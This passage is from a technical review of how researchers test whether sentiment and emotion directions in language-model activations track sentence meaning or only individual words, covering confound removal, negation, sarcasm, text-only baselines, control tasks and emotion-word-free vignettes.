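The filter is suited to removing differences that vary from pair to pair, because a latent that responds to them has similar averages on both sides. It would keep a confound shared across pairs and could even strengthen it. Suppose a latent for sentiment differs by 1 between the two sides, with a variance of 0.5 on each, which gives it a score of 1. A latent for some habit of wording differs by only 0.4, but its variance is 0.1 on each side, so its score is 2. The filter then ranks the wording latent above the sentiment latent and amplifies it. Zhao and colleagues describe their target as random noise in the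 dataset, which does not include a shared confound.

### When removal deletes the sentiment

A researcher who knows the confound could also train a probe for it and remove the direction the probe finds. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can go wrong even in very favourable conditions. They assume that separate parts of the activation carry the confound and the feature of interest, and that the confound can be predicted perfectly from its own part alone. The probe still puts some weight on the feature of interest if that feature is correlated with the confound among the examples closest to the boundary between the classes. Using both parts doesn't improve accuracy, but it widens the gap between the classes, and standard training favours the widest possible gap.

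In an invented case with one coordinate for sentiment and one for a confound, a perfect probe for the confound would have the direction $(0, 1)$. Because the two coordinates are correlated, training produces $(0.6, 0.8)$ instead. Removing this direction leaves only the part at right angles to it, which is 0.8 times the sentiment minus 0.6 times the confound.

| Sentiment | Confound | What remains after removal |
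|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.2 |
| +1 | −1 | 1.4 |
| −1 | +1 | −1.4 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.2 |

Before the removal, the confound did not affect the sentiment coordinate. Afterwards, two equally positive texts score 0.2 and 1.4 depending on the confound, because the confound is still present, with its sign reversed, and is now mixed with the sentiment. Only one dimension remains, so a second round of removal would delete everything. Kumar and colleagues prove that repeated rounds can eventually destroy all the information in an activation.

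They confirmed this with classifiers they had built not to use the confound, so a sound removal method should not have affected them. One task was to decide whether a sentence contradicts another, with negation words such as "nobody" and "never" as the confound. Whenever contradiction and negation were correlated in the data used for removal, accuracy eventually fell to chance. When the task was to judge the sentiment of tweets and the confound was the author's race, accuracy fell below 60 per cent. In an artificial dataset where the two labels were correlated, stopping removal as soon as accuracy dropped left a classifier that depended on the confound more than it had at the start. Another common method, training the model to defeat a probe for the confound, also failed to remove the confound fully.

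The negation task kept its accuracy only when contradiction and negation were uncorrelated, as they are in a crossed dataset. Sofroniew and colleagues instead avoid the correlation by using neutral text to find the directions they remove. This avoids the specific error that Kumar and colleagues describe, but it still loses sentiment information that overlaps with a neutral component.

A researcher can find a clean direction for negation in the four-cell example by averaging "not bad" and "not good" and subtracting the average of "good" and "bad". Word sentiment and sentence sentiment both cancel, leaving only the presence of "not". This takes all four cells, because "good" and "not bad" also differ in word sentiment, and "good" and "not good" also differ in sentence sentiment. But a researcher who has all four can compute the sentence sentiment direction directly, without having to remove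 the negation direction. Kumar and colleagues likewise recommend changing the texts where possible, although the result then depends on how varied the changes are.

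## Tests that change the words but keep the sentiment

A researcher can test what a sentiment direction tracks by measuring activations along it on new texts. The measurement should stay the same when only the words change, and it should change when the sentiment does, even if the words stay the same. Tests that change only the words are easier to build, but a direction that merely tracks positive and negative words passes most of them.

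### Word sentiment and sentence sentiment

Word sentiment is how positive or negative a word is by itself. Sentence sentiment is how positive or negative the sentence is as a whole. In "The soup was good" the two agree, so a probe that detects either one gets the right answer. They disagree in the invented sentences below.

| Text | A probe for word sentiment | A probe for sentence sentiment |
|---|---|---|
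| "The soup was not bad." | Negative, because of "bad" | Mildly positive |
| "Lovely, they cancelled the train again." | Positive, because of "lovely" | Negative |
| "My brother calls the film terrible, but he has no taste." | Negative, because of "terrible" | Positive |

Before testing a probe on quoted opinions, researchers need to decide whose sentiment the labels describe. "Critics called the film terrible" reports a low opinion without endorsing it, so the label could describe the critics' sentiment or the writer's. If a dataset mixes the two conventions, even a perfect probe for sentence sentiment will look inaccurate.

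A probe may also follow a mixture. Let $w$ be the word sentiment and $t$ the sentence sentiment, each either +1 or −1, and suppose the reading is

$$r = \alpha w + \beta t$$

In plain sentences $w$ and $t$ are equal, so the reading is $(\alpha + \beta)w$, which reveals only the sum of the two weights. The reading is $-\alpha - \beta$ for "bad" and $\beta - \alpha$ for "not bad". If these readings are −1.0 and +0.4, then $\alpha$ is 0.3 and $\beta$ is 0.7. The reading for "not bad" is positive whenever $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, so a probe can label every "not bad" as positive even if almost half of its reading on plain sentences comes from the word.

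### New words, word classes and languages

The weakest useful test is to try the directions on unseen words. Tigges and colleagues found their directions using 55 adjectives, then tested them on prompts with 30 held-out adjectives and with verbs that they had not used to find the directions. Accuracy on the original 55 adjectives is not evidence that the directions represent sentiment, because a linear probe in a high-dimensional activation space can fit almost any labelling of so few words.

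Directional patching replaces the component of an activation along one direction with its value from another text, in this case a prompt of opposite sentiment. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, patching along the difference in means reversed the model's preference between positive and negative continuations in 81.8 per cent of cases at the best layer. Patching along a random direction never reversed it.

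Testing on unseen words rules out a memorised list of adjectives as the explanation. The verbs also rule out features specific to adjectives, though there are only eight verbs. Anything that positive adjectives and verbs share, including higher frequency and a feeling of control, could still explain the result. So could the sentiment of the individual words, since the unseen words have it too.

Testing in another language removes some of the remaining confounds. Tigges and colleagues derived a sentiment direction from English adjectives and used it to colour-code the opening of *Harry Potter* in French. The extreme readings looked sensible, though they describe this kind of evidence as qualitative. French is also an easy test, because "horrible", "terrible" and "excellent" are spelled the same in both languages.

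Chinese is a harder test. In *Emo-H2A*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) wanted to control a robot's face from a language model's activations, so they needed a measure of valence for each token. They took the 50 most positive and 50 most negative single-token words in a lexicon of human ratings. For each word, they used its output vector, which the model compares with its last activation to score that word as the next token. Their valence axis was the difference between the two groups' mean vectors.

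In a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, scores along this axis had a rank correlation of 0.837 with human ratings of held-out words. When Liu and colleagues built the axis from Chinese words instead, the correlation was 0.823. English spelling cannot explain the Chinese result, but word frequency might, if positive words are more common than negative ones in Chinese as well as in English. The test scores words in isolation, so it can only measure the sentiment of individual words.

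### Arbitrary web text

All the English prompts so far are about films. To see whether their directions worked elsewhere, Tigges and colleagues ran the smallest GPT-2 model on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. They read each token's activation in the first layer and took the 0.1 per cent of tokens with the most extreme readings at either end. They then used GPT-4 to label tokens as positive, neutral or negative, giving it 20 tokens of context around each one. The second column of the table gives the agreement between GPT-4's labels and the directions, and the other columns are for a test of negation.

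| Method for finding the direction | Agreement with GPT-4 | Negated words that changed sign | Median size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 80% | 89% | 45% |
| Logistic regression | 89% | 100% | 86% |
| K-means (sorting activations into two clusters without labels) | 78% | 96% | 69% |
| First principal component | 81% | 78% | 44% |
| Distributed alignment search (training a direction for patching) | 86% | 96% | 107% |

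The agreement of 78 to 89 per cent makes it unlikely that the directions depend on the film template. It is weak evidence about sentence sentiment, because in the first layer the model has had little opportunity to combine a word with its neighbours. Tigges and colleagues present the result as showing that the directions capture lexical sentiment, or word sentiment. The figures also cover only the extremes, and the researchers made only a cursory check of GPT-4's labels.

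Hollowell ran a newer version of this test on 47,274 documents, using the 171 emotion vectors from the replication on Gemma 2. At least 52 per cent of the vectors reached their highest reading on a token that names no concept, such as a negation contraction. Even when a document contained the emotion's own name, that word had the document's highest reading only 6.1 per cent of the time.

So these vectors are not simple detectors of emotion words. It is less clear whether the odd peaks are errors. The activation at a word like "don't" reflects everything before it, and Hollowell found high readings across emotionally relevant stretches of text, not just at single tokens. But some peaks occur in text with no emotional relevance. Researchers may therefore reach different conclusions about a direction depending on whether they judge it by its top tokens or by passages.

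### Negation

Negation is the simplest way to keep a word and reverse the sentiment. Tigges and colleagues wrote 27 examples, such as "You never fail" and "I don't like you". They read the activation at the negated word in layers 1 and 10 of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 12 layers. Activations at words such as "fail" and "doubt" began on the negative side and moved to the positive side after a few layers. Between 78 and 100 per cent of the readings changed sign, depending on the method.

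A direction that tracks only the sentiment of individual words could not produce this result, so the test rules out pure word sentiment, at least in the later layers. The direction could still track a mixture of word and phrase sentiment. For the difference in means, the median change was only 45 per cent of a full reversal, measured from the average activation. Some word sentiment may remain in the reading, or the reading may be accurate, since "never fail" need not be as positive as "fail" is negative. Comparing the readings with human ratings of the whole phrases would help distinguish these explanations.

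The sample has only 27 examples. For the difference in means, 89 per cent is 24 examples, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 72 to 96 per cent. Even the probe's 27 out of 27 is compatible with a true failure rate of about one in ten. These calculations also treat the examples as a random sample of negated sentences, but the researchers wrote them. The examples contain little of what makes negation difficult in ordinary writing, such as a "not" far from the word it reverses, or a phrase like "not only good but cheap", where "not" reverses nothing.

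A sentiment direction can also pass a badly designed negation test if it overlaps with a direction for "not". *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compares activations for phrases with and without "not" in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and finds a consistent "not" direction from the early layers on. Suppose the overlap makes "not" add a fixed positive amount to every sentiment reading. If that amount is large enough, "not bad" will read as positive, but "not good" will read as even more positive than "good". A test containing only negated negative words would miss this error. The examples of Tigges and colleagues and the four-cell dataset of "good", "bad" and their negations guard against it by including negated positive words too, since no fixed shift can reverse both kinds.

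Probes for truth can fail this kind of test badly. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in a Llama model with 30 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy on six datasets was between 72.2 and 97.3 per cent. It fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases to below chance, and adding other negated statements to the training data did not solve the problem.

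Accuracy below chance is more informative than accuracy at chance. A probe that ignored "not" would label "Paris is not in France" as true because it labels "Paris is in France" as true, and would get every negated statement wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that their probes had learned some feature that merely correlates with truth in the training data. Yetman replies that such a probe still shows that the activations carry information about truth, if only indirectly. The same defence applies to a sentiment probe that responds to individual words. It may classify ordinary reviews well, but that would not justify calling its direction the model's encoding of sentence sentiment.

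*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) challenges the general conclusion and proposes that success depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. It trains probes on affirmative statements about one of six topics and tests them on negated statements about the same topic. It counts any ranking score above 0.5 as success, so a probe can pass while still making many mistakes. If the hypothesis is right, though, researchers would have to repeat the negation test for every model, and a result from GPT-2 would be weak evidence about current ones.

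### Comparing layers

Tigges and colleagues tested sentiment directions from their simple templates on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from real film reviews. They patched activations along these directions and found that the directions transferred best near the middle of the model. They reasoned that a direction representing only individual words should work best near the start, where activations are closest to the input tokens, or near the end, where the model turns them into a next token. They speculate that the model forms abstract concepts near the middle.

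A peak in the middle layers is good evidence that the direction involves more than the input tokens. It does not show what the earlier layers added, which might be the sentiment of the sentence or just a better representation of a word's intended sense, so this comparison is weaker than the negation test, in which the correct answer changes while the word stays the same.

Arousal seems to depend less on vocabulary than valence does. In Hollowell's replication, the input tokens alone gave much of the valence structure, but their correlation with arousal was only 0.18. The arousal correlation rose to 0.67 two-thirds of the way through the network. This higher figure is not very secure, because it held only in the late layers and with the full list of 171 emotions.

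Positive and negative sentiment may also develop at different depths. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) took sentences giving good, bad and neutral news on the same subject, such as an acceptance, a rejection and an email from the same PhD programme, and inserted activations from the good or bad version into the neutral one to find which layer most affected the model's next word. In three small Llama and Qwen models, this layer was typically 14 to 27 per cent of the way through the network for bad news and 53 to 66 per cent for good news.

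One explanation Venkatesh offers is that a shallow detector can recognize bad news from distinctive words like "rejected" and "failed", whereas recognizing good news requires more context. If so, a difference in means at an early layer would compare a strong bad-news signal with a good-news signal the model has not yet computed. The resulting direction might mostly detect negative words.

### The same topic and the same quotation

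Venkatesh also tested whether the models respond to the outcome or only to the topic, by comparing the probability of replies such as "congratulations" with that of a second group of words. A pair of sentences counts as a flip if, relative to the neutral sentence, good news moves the balance towards congratulations and bad news moves it away. The flip rates in the three models were 69, 80 and 85 per cent, which Venkatesh compares with a chance level of 50 per cent.

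That chance level is too high. A model that responded only to the topic would move the same way for both sentences and never flip. If the two movements were random and independent, a quarter of the pairs would flip. The case against topic detection is therefore stronger than Venkatesh claims. But the flip rates add little to simpler figures in the paper. The smallest model moved in the right direction for 79 per cent of the good news and 88 per cent of the bad news, and the product of these rates is 69.5 per cent. The products for the other two models are 79.1 and 84.6 per cent.

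The test does not control for the sentiment of individual words, because it swaps "accepted" for "rejected". Another weakness is that the second group of reply words consists of "okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary", "received" and "sorry", of which only "sorry" is at all negative. A low score may therefore mean that the model is preparing a neutral reply rather than an unhappy one.

Sarcasm makes a better test, since the words can stay the same while the sentiment changes. Liu and colleagues built 200 sets of three texts from a collection of sarcastic remarks. Each text describes a situation and then quotes a remark about it. In the sarcastic version, a positive remark follows something unpleasant, while in the sincere version the same remark follows something pleasant. The third version pairs the unpleasant situation with an openly negative remark.

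In the small Qwen2.5 model, the reading at the end of the text was 0.19 lower for the sarcastic version than for the sincere one, on a scale from −1 to 1. At the main positive word inside the quotation, such as "well", it was 0.22 lower. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the drops were 0.20 and 0.16. A direction that depended only on the current word would have given identical readings for both versions, so the test rules out that explanation. It does so on newer models and with far more examples than the 27 negated sentences.

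Liu and colleagues conclude that the readings reflect the situation and not fixed word meanings. The situation, however, is described in words of its own, and those words differ between the two versions. A direction that simply carried negative word sentiment forward from the first half of the text would also read lower in the second half, with no grasp of sarcasm. In the unpleasant situations, the sarcastic and openly negative remarks gave readings within 0.15 of each other in 81.5 per cent of the sets. This is what one would expect if the model recognised the sarcasm. But one would expect it equally if the reading followed the situation and ignored the remark. (A margin of 0.15 is also generous when the main effect is 0.19.)

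The missing combination is a pleasant situation followed by a negative remark. If the reading stayed high there, the direction would be following the situation alone. Another useful test would be a sincere compliment after bad news, such as thanks to a stranger who helped after an accident. If the direction represents sentence sentiment, the reading should rise at the compliment, even though it follows the same unpleasant words as a sarcastic compliment would.

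The way Liu and colleagues built their axis adds another explanation. Let $h$ be the final activation, and let $\bar u_+$ and $\bar u_-$ be the average output vectors of the positive and negative words. Apart from scaling, the reading is

$$h \cdot (\bar u_+ - \bar u_-) = h \cdot \bar u_+ - h \cdot \bar u_-$$

The right-hand side is the average next-token score of the positive words minus that of the negative words. The reading at "well" therefore measures whether the model predicts that positive words will come next. A story about a mishap makes negative words more likely whether or not the speaker is sarcastic. This objection would apply less to a probe trained on activations from the middle layers.

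### What the words alone can achieve

Researchers can also measure how well a text-only baseline does, meaning a classifier that doesn't use the model's activations. The simplest is a bag of words, which counts the words in a text and ignores their order. An n-gram classifier also counts short sequences, so it can learn that "not bad" is positive. A classifier can also use a sentence embedding, a single vector for the whole text produced by a separate model trained to give similar texts similar vectors.

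These baselines rule out different explanations for a probe's accuracy. A bag-of-words classifier gives "bad" the same weight wherever it occurs. An n-gram classifier can handle "not bad" if the phrase was in its training data, but if the adjective is new, it has a learned weight only for "not". Negated sentences with unseen adjectives are therefore a hard test for both. Sentence embeddings come from a neural network that may itself combine words, so a probe that does no better than this baseline could still be tracking the sentiment of the whole sentence.

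*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) derives a sentiment direction from nine short emotional stories and their paraphrases. On a standard set of film-review sentences, the direction has a ranking score of 0.832, slightly above the 0.793 for sentence embeddings and below the 0.912 for a separate 355-million-parameter language model with no training on the task. Most film-review sentences probably use positive words for praise and negative words for complaint, so these overall scores are weak evidence of how well the direction works on sentences whose words differ in sentiment from the sentence as a whole.

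Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, used texts whose wording suggests the wrong answer. Their probes predict three properties of a user's request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs any processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something in the world. The researchers trained the probes and three baselines on the same 1,600 requests, then tested them on 920 ordinary requests and 220 misleading ones, each aimed at one of the properties. In one misleading request, the phrase "Current Stock" suggests a need to look up live inventory, but it is only the title of a report, and the request already includes the number the user wants.

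| Method | Ordinary requests, all three properties right | Misleading requests, targeted property right | Misleading requests, all three right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.3% | 61.8% | 38.6% |
| N-grams | 86.0% | 62.3% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 62.3% | 37.3% |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 79.1% | 60.5% |

The probe beat the best baseline by 8 points on ordinary requests and by almost 17 on the misleading ones, so it uses information that the baselines lack. Vocabulary could explain part of the gap, because a bag-of-words classifier cannot use words that are missing from its 1,600 training requests. Sentence embeddings do not have this limitation, but they did no better, which suggests that vocabulary is not the main reason.

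Misleading wording reduced the share of requests for which the probe got all three properties right from 94.0 to 60.5 per cent, and Choo and colleagues found similar falls in three other models. They point out that language models wrote and screened the misleading requests, and they treat the result as a targeted stress test. Sentiment researchers could copy the design with a few hundred sentences such as "I loved nothing about it" and report the baselines' results alongside the probe's.

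Probes for malicious requests had the opposite outcome. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to tell malicious requests from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98 per cent accurate on held-out requests from the same datasets, but a simple statistical classifier (naive Bayes) that used only n-grams nearly matched them, with most scores above 95 per cent. The probes' accuracy fell sharply on new datasets.

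Further tests showed that the probes relied on typical phrasing and trigger words. They classified between 40 and 80 per cent of harmless questions containing alarming vocabulary as harmful. Probes on the first, middle and last layers failed in much the same way, so choosing a middle layer does not avoid the problem. Yet the language models answered correctly at least 96.5 per cent of the time when Wang and colleagues asked them directly whether a request was harmful. The models could therefore tell harmful requests from harmless ones, even though the probes trained on their activations had learned a different distinction. A sentiment probe's failure on "not bad" would likewise not prove that the model misinterprets the phrase.

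### Control tasks

A probe with enough capacity can learn a label for each word and owe its accuracy to memory. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and train a second probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and remembering its label. The selectivity of a probe is

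$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Their main example is predicting a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two were about equally accurate on the real task, but the network could have reached nearly the same accuracy by memorising words.

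Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word. This is a reason to distrust a sentiment probe's high accuracy on an early layer.

Later work found problems with the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that fixed random labels make the task unnatural, because a word like "love" must always be a noun or always be a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.48 per cent on a control task. Selectivity would have ranked it as the worst of the probes, but the paper's other tests ranked it as the one that learned least by itself. A high control score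 can evidently come from the model's own abilities as well as from the probe's memory.

Control tasks have a more basic limitation for sentiment, because a probe for word sentiment would also have high selectivity. Word sentiment follows a pattern that extends to new words, unlike the random labels of a control task, so the probe would score well on the real task and badly on the control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, nevertheless takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property. Control tasks rule out memorisation of individual words, which a test on unseen adjectives already does.

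A control can instead target a suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning let a model recover the right answer. Activations from earlier positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis had higher ranking scores than their controls, by an average of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model.

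A sentiment researcher could do the same with words by shuffling the labels among sentences that contain the same adjective. The control probe could still learn that sentences with "bad" are usually negative, but not how to tell "bad" from "not bad". The gap between the two probes would measure how much the real probe detects beyond the word. This requires a dataset in which each adjective occurs in both positive and negative sentences. In the movie-review prompts, every adjective has only one label, so shuffling would change nothing and the gap would be zero.

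## Tests with no sentiment words at all

Implied sentiment is sentiment that a text conveys by describing a situation, without using words that are positive or negative by themselves. An invented example is "The vet came back with the empty carrier and asked us to sit down." Most readers would take this as bad news, although it contains no word like "sad" or "terrible".

Removing every sentiment word is a stricter test of a sentiment direction than replacing one sentiment word with another. A direction that tracks only word sentiment still gives the right reading when "dreadful" replaces "terrible", but it has no signal to track when there are no sentiment words. In the mixture $r = \alpha w + \beta t$, where $w$ is word sentiment and $t$ is sentence sentiment, setting $w$ to zero leaves only $\beta t$. Reducing $w$ to exactly zero is difficult because words like "funeral" and "holiday" have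 unpleasant or pleasant associations without expressing an opinion.

The most thorough tests of this kind concern emotions, so their results need some translation before they apply to sentiment.

### Ninety-six stories without emotion words

*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) asked whether probes for emotion detect emotional meaning or only emotion words like "devastated". Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 vignettes that convey emotion only through events and behaviour. One conveys grief through a table set for two, with an untouched plate and an urn. The vignettes cover eight emotions: rage, terror, grief, loathing, ecstasy, admiration, amazement and vigilance. Each emotion has four vignettes on each of three topics. For grief, the topics are a death, the end of a career and the end of a relationship.

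The rules for the vignettes excluded emotion words, sentiment phrases and descriptions of anyone's inner state. To check this, Keeman searched the vignettes for 20 to 25 words for each of six emotions, and for about 35 positive and 35 negative words. The great majority of vignettes contained none of the listed emotion words. For comparison, Keeman wrote 96 neutral texts on the same topics and took 80 texts with explicit emotion words from a crowdsourced collection.

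The six models were the base and chat versions of two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and a Gemma model with 9 billion. Two worked examples containing emotion words came before each text, and the probes read the activation at the colon after "Answer". The examples do not seem to matter much, since the smaller Llama chat model scored 0.938 without them and 0.934 with them at telling the eight emotions apart.

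These scores are AUROC values. AUROC is the technical name for the ranking score in earlier sections and stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of emotional texts that a probe detects against its share of false alarms as the threshold changes. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen emotional text scores higher than a randomly chosen neutral one. If $s(p)$ is the score of an emotional text $p$ from the set $P$, and $s(n)$ is the score of a neutral text $n$ from the set $N$, then

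$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } s(p) > s(n)}{|P| \times |N|}$$

with ties counting as half. Suppose two emotional texts score 0.9 and 0.6, and two neutral texts score 0.7 and 0.2. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Even a perfect score of 1 does not show how far apart the two groups are.

The AUROC for telling emotional vignettes from neutral texts was 1.000 in all six models. It reached this level between 9 and 38 per cent of the way through the network. Telling the eight emotions apart was harder, as the table shows.

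| Model | Trained and tested on texts with emotion words | Trained and tested on vignettes | Trained with emotion words, tested on vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, base | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 |
| Llama 1B, chat | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 |
| Llama 8B, base | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 |
| Llama 8B, chat | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 |
| Gemma 9B, base | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 |
| Gemma 9B, chat | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 |

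Without emotion words, the scores fell by 1 to 7 per cent, and fell least in the larger models. Keeman concludes that models do not need emotion words to detect whether a text is emotional, but partly depend on them to identify the emotion.

The fall looks small partly because the scores start so close to 1. In the small Llama chat model, the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 0.1 to 6.7 per cent. Keeman compares the eight-emotion scores with a chance level of 12.5 per cent, but that figure applies to accuracy. Chance is still 0.5 for the usual AUROC for several classes, which compares each class with all the others and averages the results.

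It is also uncertain how much of the fall comes from the missing words. Many crowd workers wrote the texts with emotion words, and the topics were not controlled, while one psychologist wrote all the vignettes. Adding one emotion word to each vignette and retesting would be a cleaner comparison.

### How much a perfect score proves

A linear probe can fit almost any labels on 192 texts when the activations have 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions, so a perfect score would be meaningless if the probe had trained on all of the texts. Keeman describes five-fold cross-validation for the eight-emotion probes, in which a probe trains on four-fifths of the texts and is tested on the rest, and the process repeats until every text has been in the test set. The emotional-or-neutral scores appear to come from the same procedure. If so, they cannot be due to the number of dimensions, because a probe trained on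 random labels would average about 0.5 on held-out texts.

Cross-validation does not remove a confound that all the texts share. Almost every test vignette has the same topic and emotion as some of the training vignettes, and the same author wrote them all. If Keeman tends to write emotional scenes in shorter sentences, the probe can use sentence length in every fold. Leaving out a whole topic at a time would be a stricter test, and testing on vignettes by another author would be stricter still.

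The emotional vignettes are also more vivid than the neutral texts, which are flat descriptions of procedures, so the probe could be detecting vividness instead of emotion. To test this, Keeman wrote 24 vivid neutral texts of similar length, about subjects such as calibrating a spectrometer, tidal flats and a morning market. The probe classified none of them as emotional. Their average predicted probability of being emotional was 0.04, compared with 0.999 for the emotional vignettes.

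The 0.999 adds no evidence here, because Keeman trained this probe on all 192 original texts, including the vignettes it then scored. The 0.04 does come from a test on new texts, but the test was small and covered only the small Llama chat model. With no errors in 24 texts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 12 per cent.

The vivid texts rule out vividness as the main explanation, but not plot. Keeman wrote them without human stakes, relationships, urgency or danger, so a probe that detected "something important has happened to a person" would give the same results as one that detected emotion. Separating the two would require vivid stories in which people do consequential things that nobody would feel strongly about, and these are hard to write.

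The average score of the vivid texts fell from 0.32 at layer 0, where some scored above 0.5, to 0.04 by layer 10. Keeman's explanation is that the early scores reflect vocabulary and later layers correct them. This is plausible, but layer 0 cannot be the raw token embedding that Keeman says it is. The embedding of a colon is the same after every story, so it could not produce different scores.

The study's largest gap is the lack of a text-only baseline trained on the vignettes. The keyword check used fixed word lists, which do not include "urn". A bag-of-words classifier could learn from the training vignettes that "urn", "plate" and "withdrawal" tend to occur in emotional ones. Hollowell's results are a reason to take this possibility seriously. Hollowell computed emotion vectors from input embeddings alone, and although the stories avoid naming their emotion, the pattern of similarities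 among these vectors matched the pattern at the main layer with a score of 0.882, where 1 is a perfect match.

Keeman's tests of how the activations cluster gave less clear results than the probes. In four of the six models, activations grouped more by whether the text contained emotion words than by which emotion it conveyed. Keeman also tested whether vignettes of one emotion resemble each other across topics more than they resemble vignettes of other emotions. None of the 48 tests was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But with only four vignettes per topic, the tests had a 20 to 40 per cent chance of detecting differences of the size observed, so they are inconclusive.

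Another experiment copied activations from texts with emotion words into the model's processing of vignettes. Copying counted as successful if it moved the model's answer towards the emotion of the source text. It succeeded in all 17 pairs with different emotions and in up to seven of eight with the same emotion. Keeman concludes that the copied activations carry a general signal that a text is emotional. But moving the answer for a grief vignette towards rage would show that the activations carried rage specifically, which is the opposite of that conclusion.

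### The 480-text battery

A month later, Keeman (2026) published a larger set of texts in *AIPsy-Affect*. It has 192 vignettes about the same eight emotions in six areas of life, and 192 neutral texts, each matched to one vignette. Another 48 vignettes describe milder versions of the situations, and 48 vivid texts have no emotional content. The extra topics make it easier to tell a response to rage from a response to stories about money.

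The main improvement is the matched pairs, which prevent a probe from succeeding by detecting family members or bank statements. In one vignette, a man finds that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund through six withdrawals over nine months. In the neutral version, the fund has grown by four per cent, and the record shows six automatic deposits over nine months. Both versions include the man, the brother, the daughter, the papers and the phone, and they are 82 and 81 words long.

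Keeman correctly writes that no probe can separate the pairs by the presence of emotion keywords, but other words differ, and a probe can still succeed by detecting "zero" and "withdrawal". The neutral version is also mildly good news because the fund has grown, so a researcher who subtracted its activations from the vignette's would be comparing betrayal with a small success.

Keeman ran three text classifiers on the battery, and the results can be used to estimate how well word choice distinguishes the vignettes from the neutral texts. VADER is a simple sentiment tool that mostly adds up fixed ratings of individual words. It gave the vignette the more positive score in 11,500.5 of the 36,864 possible pairs of a vignette and a neutral text, counting ties as half. It therefore rated the vignette as more negative in the other 69 per cent, an AUROC of 0.69. A neural classifier trained to recognise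 emotions in context did only slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.73 by the same calculation.

Keeman replies that none of the 441 strongly rated VADER words in the battery names an emotion. The most frequent include "hand", "clean", "wrong", "death", "died" and "approved". This is a good defence for a study of emotion words like "furious", but the battery still contains sentiment words, since "wrong" and "death" are negative and "approved" is positive.

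The sentiment of the words does not always match the emotion, however. VADER's median score was −0.450 for amazement and −0.190 for admiration, but slightly positive for rage (0.044), grief (0.058) and loathing (0.070). This mismatch helps test sentiment directions, because a direction that only added up word sentiment would tend to rank rage above admiration.

The neural classifier detected that the vignettes were emotional but rarely identified the emotion. It labelled 5.2 per cent of them correctly, compared with 82.5 per cent of texts with emotion words, and tended to label the vignettes as disgust whatever the emotion was. Keeman sees the same pattern in the probes, but the resemblance is loose because the probes identified the emotions well.

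Several weaknesses remain. Keeman wrote all the texts, in English and in the third person, and no independent readers have confirmed which emotions they convey. The vivid neutral texts still lack human stakes, since they describe things like a lathe cutting brass. Keeman warns that the neutral versions of admiration and amazement may simply be less interesting than the originals. The paper reports no new probe results, so the perfect scores still come from the original 192 texts.

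### Unnamed emotions and changing numbers

Sofroniew and colleagues ran two smaller checks on the emotion vectors they had extracted from stories written by Claude. In the first, they wrote twelve user messages, each describing a situation that suggests one emotion without naming it. For sadness, the user's dog has died after fourteen years and the user does not know what to do with its things. For fear, someone is breaking into the user's home and the phone is nearly dead. The researchers compared the activation just before Claude's reply with each of the twelve emotion vectors, and the similarities were strongest for the intended emotions.

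The messages avoid naming the emotion, but some still contain sentiment words. The message for guilt includes "I feel terrible", and the one for love includes "grateful". With only one message for each of the twelve emotions, the test also can't separate an emotion from its topic. The "loving" vector responded to all twelve messages, including the one about a break-in. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that this comes from Claude's tendency to reply with empathy, so a measurement at this position may reflect the coming reply as well as the message.

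The second check is more tightly controlled. The researchers wrote templates in which only a number changes, such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", with doses from safe to dangerous. The readings along the emotion vectors changed with the number. Because the rest of the text stays the same, word sentiment, sentence structure and the habits of a text generator cannot explain the change. To respond appropriately, the model has to combine the number with "mg" and "tylenol".

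Even when only a number changes between prompts, the readings could have several explanations. The dangerous doses are larger and less common, so the readings could reflect size alone, or surprise. A set of templates can rule out size if a larger number is bad in some of them and good in others. In an invented pair, "I have been waiting {X} hours for the ambulance" gets worse as the number rises, while "I have gone {X} days without a cigarette" gets better.

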